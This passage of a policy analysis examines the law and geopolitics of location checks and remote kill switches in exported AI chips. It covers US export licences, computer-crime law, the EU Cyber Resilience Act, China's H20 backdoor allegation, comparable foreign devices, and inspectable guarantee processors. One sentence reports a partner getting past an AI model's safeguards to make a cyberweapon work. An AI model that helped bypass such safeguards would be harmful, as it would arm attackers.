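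Limits like CALEA's would be useful for a location check, but CALEA's own limits don't apply to one. Nvidia is not a carrier when it sells chips, and CALEA's interception duties exclude information services and private networks, which together cover much of what a data centre does.

CALEA's design clause is also weaker than it looks because it limits only what officials can do under CALEA. If another statute let BIS specify a chip's design, CALEA would not prevent it. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act has the same weakness.

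### Bills against mandated weaknesses

Some members of Congress have tried to pass a broader ban. Under the *Secure Data Act of 2018*, a U.S. House bill, no agency could "mandate or request" that a company design or alter a product's security functions to allow an agency to watch its users or physically search the product. The bill put the same limit on court orders and made an exception for CALEA. The word "request" matters because officials can sometimes get such changes without an order, as AT&T's switch to the Clipper chip showed.

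Even if the bill had passed, it might not have stopped the government from requiring a location check. It covered only products available to the general public, and Nvidia sells its data-centre chips mainly to businesses. A court would also have had to decide whether the check altered the chip's security functions, and whether locating a chip amounts to surveillance of its user. The check is more plausibly surveillance if the agency receives the results than if they stay with the manufacturer.

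The ban would almost certainly not have covered a kill switch, because stopping a chip involves neither surveillance nor a search. This fits the bill's purpose, since Senator Wyden's office described the target in a one-page summary, *The Secure Data Act*, as design changes that help the government spy.

Congress did not enact the 2018 bill, and versions from 2014 and 2015 had already failed, according to The Register's *New law would stop feds from demanding encryption backdoor* (2018). LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists eleven House Republicans as sponsors of a different bill with the same name, the SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026. It is a consumer-privacy bill, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *The SECURE Data Act*, and does not revive the old ban.

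The closest successor in the current Congress is the ENCRYPT Act, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2508* (2025). It repeats much of the earlier wording but would bind only state and local governments, so it would not affect a federal export rule. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved past its March 2025 referral to committees, according to Congress Docket's *ENCRYPT Act of 2025*.

### What BIS can attach to an export licence

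The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sensitive exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can attach conditions to the licences it grants. These conditions might limit who can use a product, forbid its resale without permission, or require the exporter to report on it after delivery. An exporter that breaks a condition violates the export rules.

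The 2018 Act doesn't mention disabling features, so it is unclear whether BIS can require one. Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 5,000 chips to a company that BIS doesn't quite trust. BIS could refuse, or it could approve the sale on condition that each chip stops working unless Nvidia renews the chip's operating licence every 90 days. One can argue that BIS has this power because it would be allowing a sale it could have blocked, and because the condition directly serves the purpose of export control.

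Licence conditions normally govern what an exporter does in a particular sale, but requiring a circuit-level lock would force the manufacturer to redesign the product years in advance, probably for all its customers. A court might want clearer instructions from Congress before it let an agency impose such a requirement through a licence. This objection is weaker for a lock that Nvidia could add through firmware to the chips in one shipment.

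BIS could probably impose the firmware version on a licensed sale, but no court appears to have ruled on such a condition. The 2018 Act's limits on judicial review would make a ruling hard to get, and an exporter would have a commercial reason to accept the condition and make the sale.

Licence conditions apply only to exports that need a licence, but BIS can add to these by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without the usual public consultation. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

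An operating licence could also extend existing rules to chips that have already been smuggled. The export regulations generally forbid a company from servicing a product it knows was exported illegally. If Nvidia issued the operating licences and learned that a chip was in Shenzhen, it might have to stop renewing that chip's licence, even if the Chip Security Act never became law.

### The order that shut off two AI models

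On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to an effect like that of a kill switch, though on software. It sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic said the department had ordered it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

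In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He called the practical effect "a global kill switch". He considered the legal authority plausible but said it depended on what the government was trying to control.

- The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
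- Some answers from the models, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.
- Use of the model over the internet is the weakest fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software, and in January the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access.

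Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein's analysis appeared. It was an "is informed" letter, as he had thought likely. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses connected with a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals from all countries. BIS had also said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release of it.

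The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws the government already knew about. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy institute. None of these accounts reports a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

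The hardest legal question in the Anthropic case wouldn't arise for chips, because shipping a chip from California to Malaysia is clearly an export. But Nvidia can't withdraw a chip that a customer has already installed, whereas Anthropic could obey within hours because its models ran on servers it controlled. A shutdown command or an expiring licence would give Nvidia a way to disable the chip, so a feature added to catch smugglers could also be used to carry out other government orders.

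The order shows that officials can act within a day, without publishing their reasons, and that the effects can spread far beyond the intended targets. But one order, soon reversed, is not enough to predict how they would use such a feature. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, and the same argument applies to chips.

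### When a seller switches off a customer's software

American courts have dealt with remote disabling in disputes between software companies and their customers. Two cases from the 1990s had quite different outcomes, and what the seller had told the customer helps explain why.

The first case, in a federal court in Minnesota, involved two farm-equipment dealers. Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* describes how they leased computers from American Computer Trust Leasing and licensed software from an affiliated company, ADP. The software licences stated that ADP could cancel them if a customer defaulted. One dealer, Farrell, fell behind on its payments. In June 1987 ADP told Farrell that service would end on 8 July unless it paid, and on that day deactivated the software. After Farrell paid, ADP turned the software back on.

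According to ADP, Farrell then unplugged its modem so that ADP could no longer reach the system, and stopped paying again.

When the leasing company sued for unpaid rent, the dealers claimed that the deactivations violated a federal racketeering law. The court rejected that claim in 1991 because ADP had a contractual right to deactivate the software.

In North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg (1996), the seller of medical-imaging software had put a "time bomb" in it, code that disables a program on a set date. According to Control Global, a trade publication, the seller added the code after the sale, through an update disk, to force the customer to accept a new licence agreement. The customer sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute. The court held that sending disabling code on a floppy disk could violate the statute if the sender meant to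 cause harm. This ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not find that the seller had broken the law.

Farrell knew the terms, was told the cutoff date and could restore its service by paying. The imaging company received an update that looked ordinary but contained a hidden deadline. For AI chips, an operating licence that the buyer accepts in the sales contract is closer to Farrell's case. A firmware update that claims to fix bugs but also starts a 90-day countdown is closer to the imaging company's.

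The comparison has limits. Farrell had only licensed the software, while a data centre normally owns its chips, even if it licenses their firmware. A second-hand buyer may have no contract with the manufacturer. In both cases the seller was also acting in its own commercial interest, without a government order.

#### The model law's limits on self-help

Lawyers call it "electronic self-help" when a software seller enforces its rights by disabling the product without going to court. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law offered to the states in 1999, limited the practice, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act.

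In the version with these limits, the seller could use electronic self-help only if the customer had separately agreed to a term allowing it. The seller also had to give 15 days' notice to a person the customer had named and describe the alleged breach. The seller could not go ahead if it had reason to know that the shutdown would cause substantial harm to public health or safety. A 2002 revision removed electronic self-help from the model law.

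These rules would have helped the hospital whose operating licence lapsed because of a mix-up. Fifteen days' notice to a named person might have been enough to correct the mistake, and if not, the public-health limit might still have prevented the shutdown. But UCITA governs a seller's response to a broken software contract, so it would not restrain a federal agency enforcing export law. Congress or BIS would have to write similar protections into the rules for chips.

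### Whose authorisation counts

The computer-crime statute has separate offences that fit the two kinds of feature. The first, as quoted in EFF's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information. It could apply to a secret location check. The second, which the imaging company relied on, covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program or command and as a result "intentionally causes damage without authorization". The statute defines damage to include making a system unavailable. The US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section explains that Congress meant this provision to cover denial-of-service attacks as well as malicious code.

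A shutdown command could therefore cause "damage" even if it left every file intact. Whether it was a crime would depend mainly on authorisation, which could come from several sources.

The simplest source of authorisation is the chips' owner. If a data centre operator signs a contract that clearly allows Nvidia to disable its chips for a breach of export rules, Nvidia has a good defence when it does so for that reason. The defence is much weaker if Nvidia uses the same command to win a dispute over an unpaid bill. A thief who steals Nvidia's key has no authorisation.

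If the owner has not agreed, the manufacturer might rely on the statute's exclusion for lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which The IT Law Wiki notes. BIS has its own enforcement agents, so an order they issued during a smuggling investigation might fall within the exclusion. It is less clear that the automatic refusal of thousands of renewals by a private company's server counts as law enforcement. Nvidia would presumably argue that doing what a valid regulation requires can't be a crime.

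The offence is also difficult to apply to an expiring licence, because it requires someone to transmit something and the chip stops when the issuer sends nothing. A prosecutor would have to point to the earlier firmware that contained the expiry rule, and the case would be weak if the owner knew about the rule when accepting that firmware.

No court appears to have applied the statute to a disabling feature that the government required a chip manufacturer to include. Even if an American judge found the shutdown lawful, it could still be illegal in the country where the chip was running.

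### Europe's duties on secure products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. It would normally cover a commercially sold AI chip. The Act excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, and several categories that have their own EU rules, such as medical devices. It has no exception for a feature that a foreign government's export law requires.

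The table applies the most relevant duties to the two features. It is an interpretation of the legal text, since no regulator has applied these duties to either feature.

| Duty on the manufacturer | Location check | Remote-disable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against unauthorised access and report possible cases | The chip should answer only servers that can prove their identity | The key that controls the feature needs very strong protection |
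| Protect programs, commands and settings from changes the user has not authorised | Little conflict if the chip can only sign a number | A serious conflict if the feature overrides the owner's settings |
| Process only the data necessary for the product's intended purpose | Timing data may be defensible, but detailed activity records are harder to justify | Little conflict, unless it relies on a location check |
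| Protect the availability of essential functions, even after an incident | Little conflict if a failed check doesn't affect the chip | A serious conflict if a mistake or an attack on the issuer stops the chip |
| Tell users about the product's purpose, security properties and foreseeable serious risks | Explain the check and what it records | Explain what can stop the chip and what a stolen key could do |

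#### Can a manufacturer write its way out?

The data-minimisation duty depends on the product's "intended purpose", which the Act defines largely by what the manufacturer says in its instructions and sales material. If Nvidia stated that its chips are for AI computing in approved locations, a location check would look necessary for that purpose, even though the owner bought the chip only to compute. A regulator might reject that argument, but the Act's wording gives it some support. Even then, keeping a year of detailed activity data would be hard to defend if a yes-or-no location result were enough.

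The manufacturer also has some discretion over which detailed requirements apply. It must assess the product's security risks and use that assessment to decide how to meet the requirements. If it thinks one doesn't apply, it must clearly justify that in its technical documents. Citing American law would explain why a chip had a kill switch, but not how the chip protected its owner's access to essential functions.

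The duty to protect against changes "not authorised by the user" could matter most. A data centre in Frankfurt might authorise a location check by installing the software itself. If it accepted an operating licence in its contract, the manufacturer could argue that it had authorised every later shutdown. But the Act doesn't specify whether a user can authorise future shutdowns in general terms, or whether consent counts if every available chip has the feature. It doesn't define "user" either, so companies that rent the data centre's chips might also be able to claim protection.

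#### Updates and licence servers

The European Union requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from updates that add functions, where this is technically feasible. An owner could then refuse a new shutdown function and still install security fixes.

The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs or takes responsibility for, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. A server that issues operating licences fits this description well, because the chip stops computing when it stops receiving them. If Nvidia ran that server, it would have to secure both the server and the chip. If BIS designed and ran the server instead, the server might fall outside the Act, but Nvidia would still be responsible for a chip that depended on it.

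#### Dates and penalties

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Chips placed on the EU market before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A substantial modification includes a change that affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements. So if Nvidia sold a chip in 2026 and added a disabling function through firmware in 2028, the update could bring that chip under the main duties.

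The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and also cover older products, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations*. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. If thieves used a stolen key to stop chips in Europe, Nvidia would have to report it. It is less clear whether Nvidia would have to report a mistaken shutdown that followed a valid American order, because the Act's definition of a severe incident includes harm to a product's ability to protect availability but doesn't mention government orders.

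A company that breaches the main security duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It must also correct a product that doesn't comply, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate. A feature that Nvidia needed to export a chip from the United States could therefore prevent it from selling the chip in Europe.

The main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act are not yet in force, so no European regulator can have enforced them against such a chip. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A further set of technical standards is due on 30 October 2027, according to the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

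Meeting the Act's security duties would not guarantee a chip access to every European buyer. Member states can still restrict products or suppliers for non-technical reasons, as long as they comply with other EU law. They can also set stricter security requirements for their own purchases. A government satisfied with the code in a location check could still object to the American company running the check, or to the American officials who could give that company orders.

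## Can a foreign government reasonably call these features backdoors?

A foreign government has good reason to treat an American off-switch in its data centres as a security threat, even if the manufacturer has announced it. American officials have treated comparable access in Chinese products the same way. But in China's best-known complaint, made in July 2025, its internet regulator alleged serious security problems in a chip already on sale, Nvidia's H20, and published no evidence of them.

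### What the regulator alleged about the H20

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market in late 2023 to comply with the US export limits of the time. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company.

The regulator's notice gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed "experts in the US AI field" had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature", in Geopolitechs' translation. Translations differ on how firmly the regulator made the charge. In Geopolitechs' version, the chips were "exposed for having serious security issues", while in the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*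 (2025), they "have been alleged to pose" serious risks.

The experts may have been people like Bill Foster, who had told Reuters earlier that year that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. If so, the regulator presented a claim about what engineers could build as a discovery about an existing product. Its notice described no test of the H20 and no specific flaw. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology, said he was "skeptical" that there was a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail, according to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

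The lack of evidence doesn't clear the H20, since a backdoor in a chip is very hard to find. But Chinese laboratories had H20s to take apart, and a regulator that had found something would have had an obvious reason to publish it. (An intelligence service might have preferred to keep the find to itself.)

Nvidia denied the charge on the day of the summons, but the state newspaper People's Daily still demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. The Sun also reported that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, insisted that hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown. Later in August, Huang said the company had made it very clear that the H20 had no security backdoor, according to 德正 (2025) at Deutsche Welle's Chinese service. But Nvidia could hardly have supplied the proof that People's Daily wanted, because documenting everything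 the H20 is supposed to do doesn't show that it does nothing else.

### What happened to purchases

On 10 August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian told consumers they could choose not to buy a chip that was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). By then, Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China later banned all H20 shipments.

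The same thing happened, more slowly, with the faster H200, which the United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 Chinese officials were preparing to allow some commercial purchases but bar the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from buying them on security grounds, according to Business Day's *Nvidia demands full upfront payment for H200 chip sales to China* (2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

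Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Security probably explains some of this. Beijing was strictest with the users who had the most to lose from a backdoor. It also reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the H200s in transit, because they had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its 25 per cent share of the sale (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). An outside laboratory inspects the chips there before they go on to China. The worry is plausible, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA staff intercepting shipped network equipment and planting surveillance tools in it.

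But Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry. Officials considered requiring each H200 buyer to also buy a quota of Chinese chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) concluded that protecting domestic chipmakers had taken priority. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump gave the same explanation after meeting Xi Jinping in May, saying that the Chinese "want to develop their own".

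Chinese companies don't seem very frightened of Nvidia. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, and that the unofficial price of an H200 server in China roughly tripled in a year. The companies may doubt the allegation, or need the chips badly enough to take the risk. Nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the backdoor allegation rather than Chinese industrial policy or the American bans.

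### What Chinese law requires

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2026. The most relevant duties are in Article 24, which was Article 22 before the amendment. They apply to anyone who supplies network products or services:

- The supplier must not install malicious programs.
- A supplier that discovers a security flaw must act on it immediately, tell users promptly and report it to the authorities.
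- If the product collects user information, the supplier must make this clear to users and get their consent.

A secret shutdown command would very likely break the first rule, although the law doesn't define "malicious program". If Nvidia disclosed the command, it could argue that a documented function is not malicious. That argument might not help much, because a separate article forbids interfering with the normal operation of other people's networks. The 2025 amendment also widened a provision on organisations abroad from attacks on China's critical infrastructure to activities that endanger the country's cybersecurity generally. The provision might now cover a California company that refused to renew the operating licence for a Chinese hospital's chips.

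A location check would probably count as collecting user information, at least if the record linked a chip to its owner. The supplier would then need to disclose the check and get consent, which is close to the criterion Nvidia set for its own software. So under this article, a location check that a Chinese buyer had knowingly accepted might be lawful.

But the regulator doesn't have to prove a breach to keep a product out. China can also open a cybersecurity review, as it did with the American memory-chip company Micron on 31 March 2023. Seven weeks later the regulator announced that Micron had failed, saying its products had serious security problems but giving no technical details. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and Geopolitechs says many other companies became wary of them. The summons to Nvidia was a milder step than a review, and under Chinese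 law a summons is not normally a penalty.

### The buyer's argument and the seller's reply

Suppose a Chinese bank runs its fraud detection on 1,000 American chips, and the seller clearly disclosed in the contract that each chip needs a new operating licence every 90 days. The bank's security team still has to plan for the licences not arriving, much as it plans for a break-in. The people who could withhold them work under a government that regards China as a rival. To the bank, a feature that lets a foreign state act on its computers against its wishes is hostile, even if the seller disclosed it.

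Durdu makes a milder version of this argument in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Durdu accepts that export control can be legitimate but warns that the United States would lose the trust of its allies as well as its rivals by putting tracking inside the chip. Durdu points to the physical trackers that have been put in some chip shipments as an alternative. These trackers are an odd example of openness, since they work best when nobody knows about them. But they stay with the crate, so unlike a firmware function, they don't remain with the owner for as long as the chip runs.

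The usual reply is that the buyer knew the terms, and that a timed location check doesn't read the buyer's data or stop the chip. The US government published its conditions for H200 sales in January 2026, including customer screening and third-party testing in the United States (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*), so a company that ordered the chips after that can't claim to have been tricked.

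This is a good reply to a company that objects to a location check, but a weaker one to its government, which never signed the contract. Alibaba consents if it accepts an American condition, but Beijing may still think that too much of China's computing now depends on Washington, and preventing such dependence is part of a government's job. The reply also doesn't cover functions added after the sale or unexpected orders, such as the one in June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off two models for all its users.

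Buyers can also apply the word "backdoor" too broadly. Any imported machine leaves its owner dependent on foreign spare parts and repairs, which the supplier's government can cut off. If every such dependence were a backdoor, the word would cover nearly every import. The word is more useful if it refers only to a capability inside the product that works against the owner. An off-switch clearly fits that definition, but a location check is a doubtful case because the harm depends on how secret the owner's sites need to be.

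### Would Americans accept the same feature from China?

Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responds to proposals from RAND and CNAS for chips that need renewable licences. Castro writes that American policymakers "would be outraged" if a foreign government tried something similar with products used in the United States, and notes that American officials were already worried that China might remotely disable cars and port cranes. Castro adds that even close allies might find an American kill switch hard to accept.

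Castro's article criticizes the off-switch and doesn't discuss timed location checks. It is also a prediction of how officials would react, while three later cases show how they did react.

#### Connected cars

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule banning most new Chinese and Russian connected cars from the American market. The ban also covers certain software from those countries starting with the 2027 model year, and the hardware that links a car to outside networks starting with the 2030 model year. The department was concerned that a foreign government could use these systems to collect data about drivers or take control of vehicles.

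Manufacturers are open about the connections. They advertise remote updates and phone apps and describe them in the manual. The department still considered the capability, together with China's legal power over the company that held it, an unacceptable risk, whatever the car's buyer had agreed to. It didn't need to find a hidden function in any particular car to decide this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this rule and would also write the regulations under the Chip Security Act, so it would have some trouble telling foreign governments that disclosure should reassure them.

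#### Yutong's buses in Norway

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in an underground mine, where the rock kept out radio signals, to see what outsiders could do to them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other an older one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics. Because this access extended to the battery and power controls, Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The Dutch bus had no such remote updates.

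Remote updating was an ordinary service function. Yutong said it followed local laws and used the data for maintenance and improvement. But the access was at best partly documented, because Ruter had to run its own test to learn how far it went. Ruter reported no misuse. It kept the buses, tightened its requirements for future purchases and began work on firewalls to control what reached the buses. Authorities in Denmark and Britain started looking into their own Yutong buses.

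#### Radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses. Inverters often have a remote connection for maintenance, which grid companies put behind a firewall. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and undocumented devices including cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. Such a device could let someone bypass the firewall.

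If the report is right, this access fits the common definitions of a backdoor far better than a car's update service does. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Energy Department told Reuters that undocumented functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know everything a product could do. This response was more careful than the Chinese regulator's response to the H20, although the public evidence is similarly thin in both cases.

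The same report described an incident much closer to a chip kill switch. Three people told Reuters that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and other countries in November 2024. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Owners reported an on-screen message saying that the inverter was not allowed in their country, which suggests that the shutdown was meant to enforce sales territories. If so, a manufacturer used a geofence to disable goods outside their approved market, as some people want Nvidia to do with chips. Reuters' sources said the incident worried American officials.

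#### How far the comparison goes

American officials were concerned in all three cases they dealt with (the cars, the undocumented radios and the disabled inverters), as were Ruter and the governments that followed its work. Secrecy increased their concern, but they remained concerned even when the features were disclosed. By that standard, China can reasonably refuse chips with a disclosed off-switch.

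The comparison supports China's complaint about the H20 less well. Ruter tested a bus and explained what it had found. The Commerce Department described a general risk and did not claim to have found a particular car that was compromised. China's regulator implied that a particular chip was compromised but presented no evidence.

The comparison is also weaker for location checks, because cars, buses and inverters can all do damage if someone else controls them. The car rule comes closest, since the Commerce Department was worried about data as well as control. But a car records where a person goes, while a timed check shows roughly where a server is. If a Chinese manufacturer wanted its equipment in Texas to answer a server in Shanghai once a week, American officials would probably keep it out of military bases and power stations, but they might not object to it in a supermarket.

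China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help the state's spies, while American courts can restrain American officials. For many countries, this difference would be a reason to trust Nvidia more than Yutong. It is less likely to reassure Beijing, which cannot expect an American court to protect Chinese data centres from American foreign policy.

### Designs that both sides could inspect

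Some of the distrust comes from not knowing what is in the chip. A proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, is meant to remove that problem. A separate guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and prove to others what the chip had done, or enforce rules about what it could do. In *Part III*, the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival countries might come to trust such a device.

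Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could review an existing design, preferably an open-source one, and demand a reason for every choice. If that wasn't enough, they could design a new one together. Unexplained choices made people suspicious of Dual_EC_DRBG, and a designer who must justify each choice to a rival has fewer places to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this would work better for software and logic than for the enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science.

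The third approach is for countries that can't cooperate even that far. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock down. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as it didn't expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie give the example of the security overhead doubling from 5 to 10 per cent, which they say need not rule the approach out.

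This would protect secrets much better than it would protect availability. If Chinese and American processors both had to approve each operation, neither side could secretly authorise something alone, but each would have a kill switch, because it could lock the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for another's chips, since deliberate flaws in the licensing function could restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

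Inspectors would also need to check that factories built what everyone had agreed on. Aarne and Petrie propose international staff at the factories, random allocation of finished devices to customers, and detailed testing of about one device in 1,000. If someone slipped *n* altered chips into production, and testing always recognised an altered chip, the chance of catching at least one would be:

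1 − (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ

Sampling has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if there are 1,000 of them, but less than a 10 per cent chance if there are 100. It therefore protects fairly well against someone who needs thousands of compromised chips, but poorly against a spy who needs a handful. It would also miss a weakness in the agreed design, because every chip would match that design.

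Britain tried something less ambitious with Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010, staff at a centre in Banbury examined its code, later under a board that included British intelligence officials. They found serious engineering faults, which the officials didn't blame on the Chinese state. For years the staff also couldn't confirm that the networks were running the code they had read. In 2020, American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers. British officials decided they could no longer vouch for its products, and the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment.

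FlexHEGs are also designed for countries that want to enforce a rule together. The United States made its export controls on its own, to hold China back. Beijing condemned the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two related measures into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would have little reason to help improve a mechanism meant to restrict its own data centres, even if it could inspect the design closely.

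A country like Malaysia, which buys the chips and isn't the target of the controls, is more likely to accept a location check that it can inspect. Its own laboratory could confirm that the circuit only signs a number. The Malaysian government would still have to decide whether to trust the American company that kept the records, and examining the chip wouldn't help it decide.
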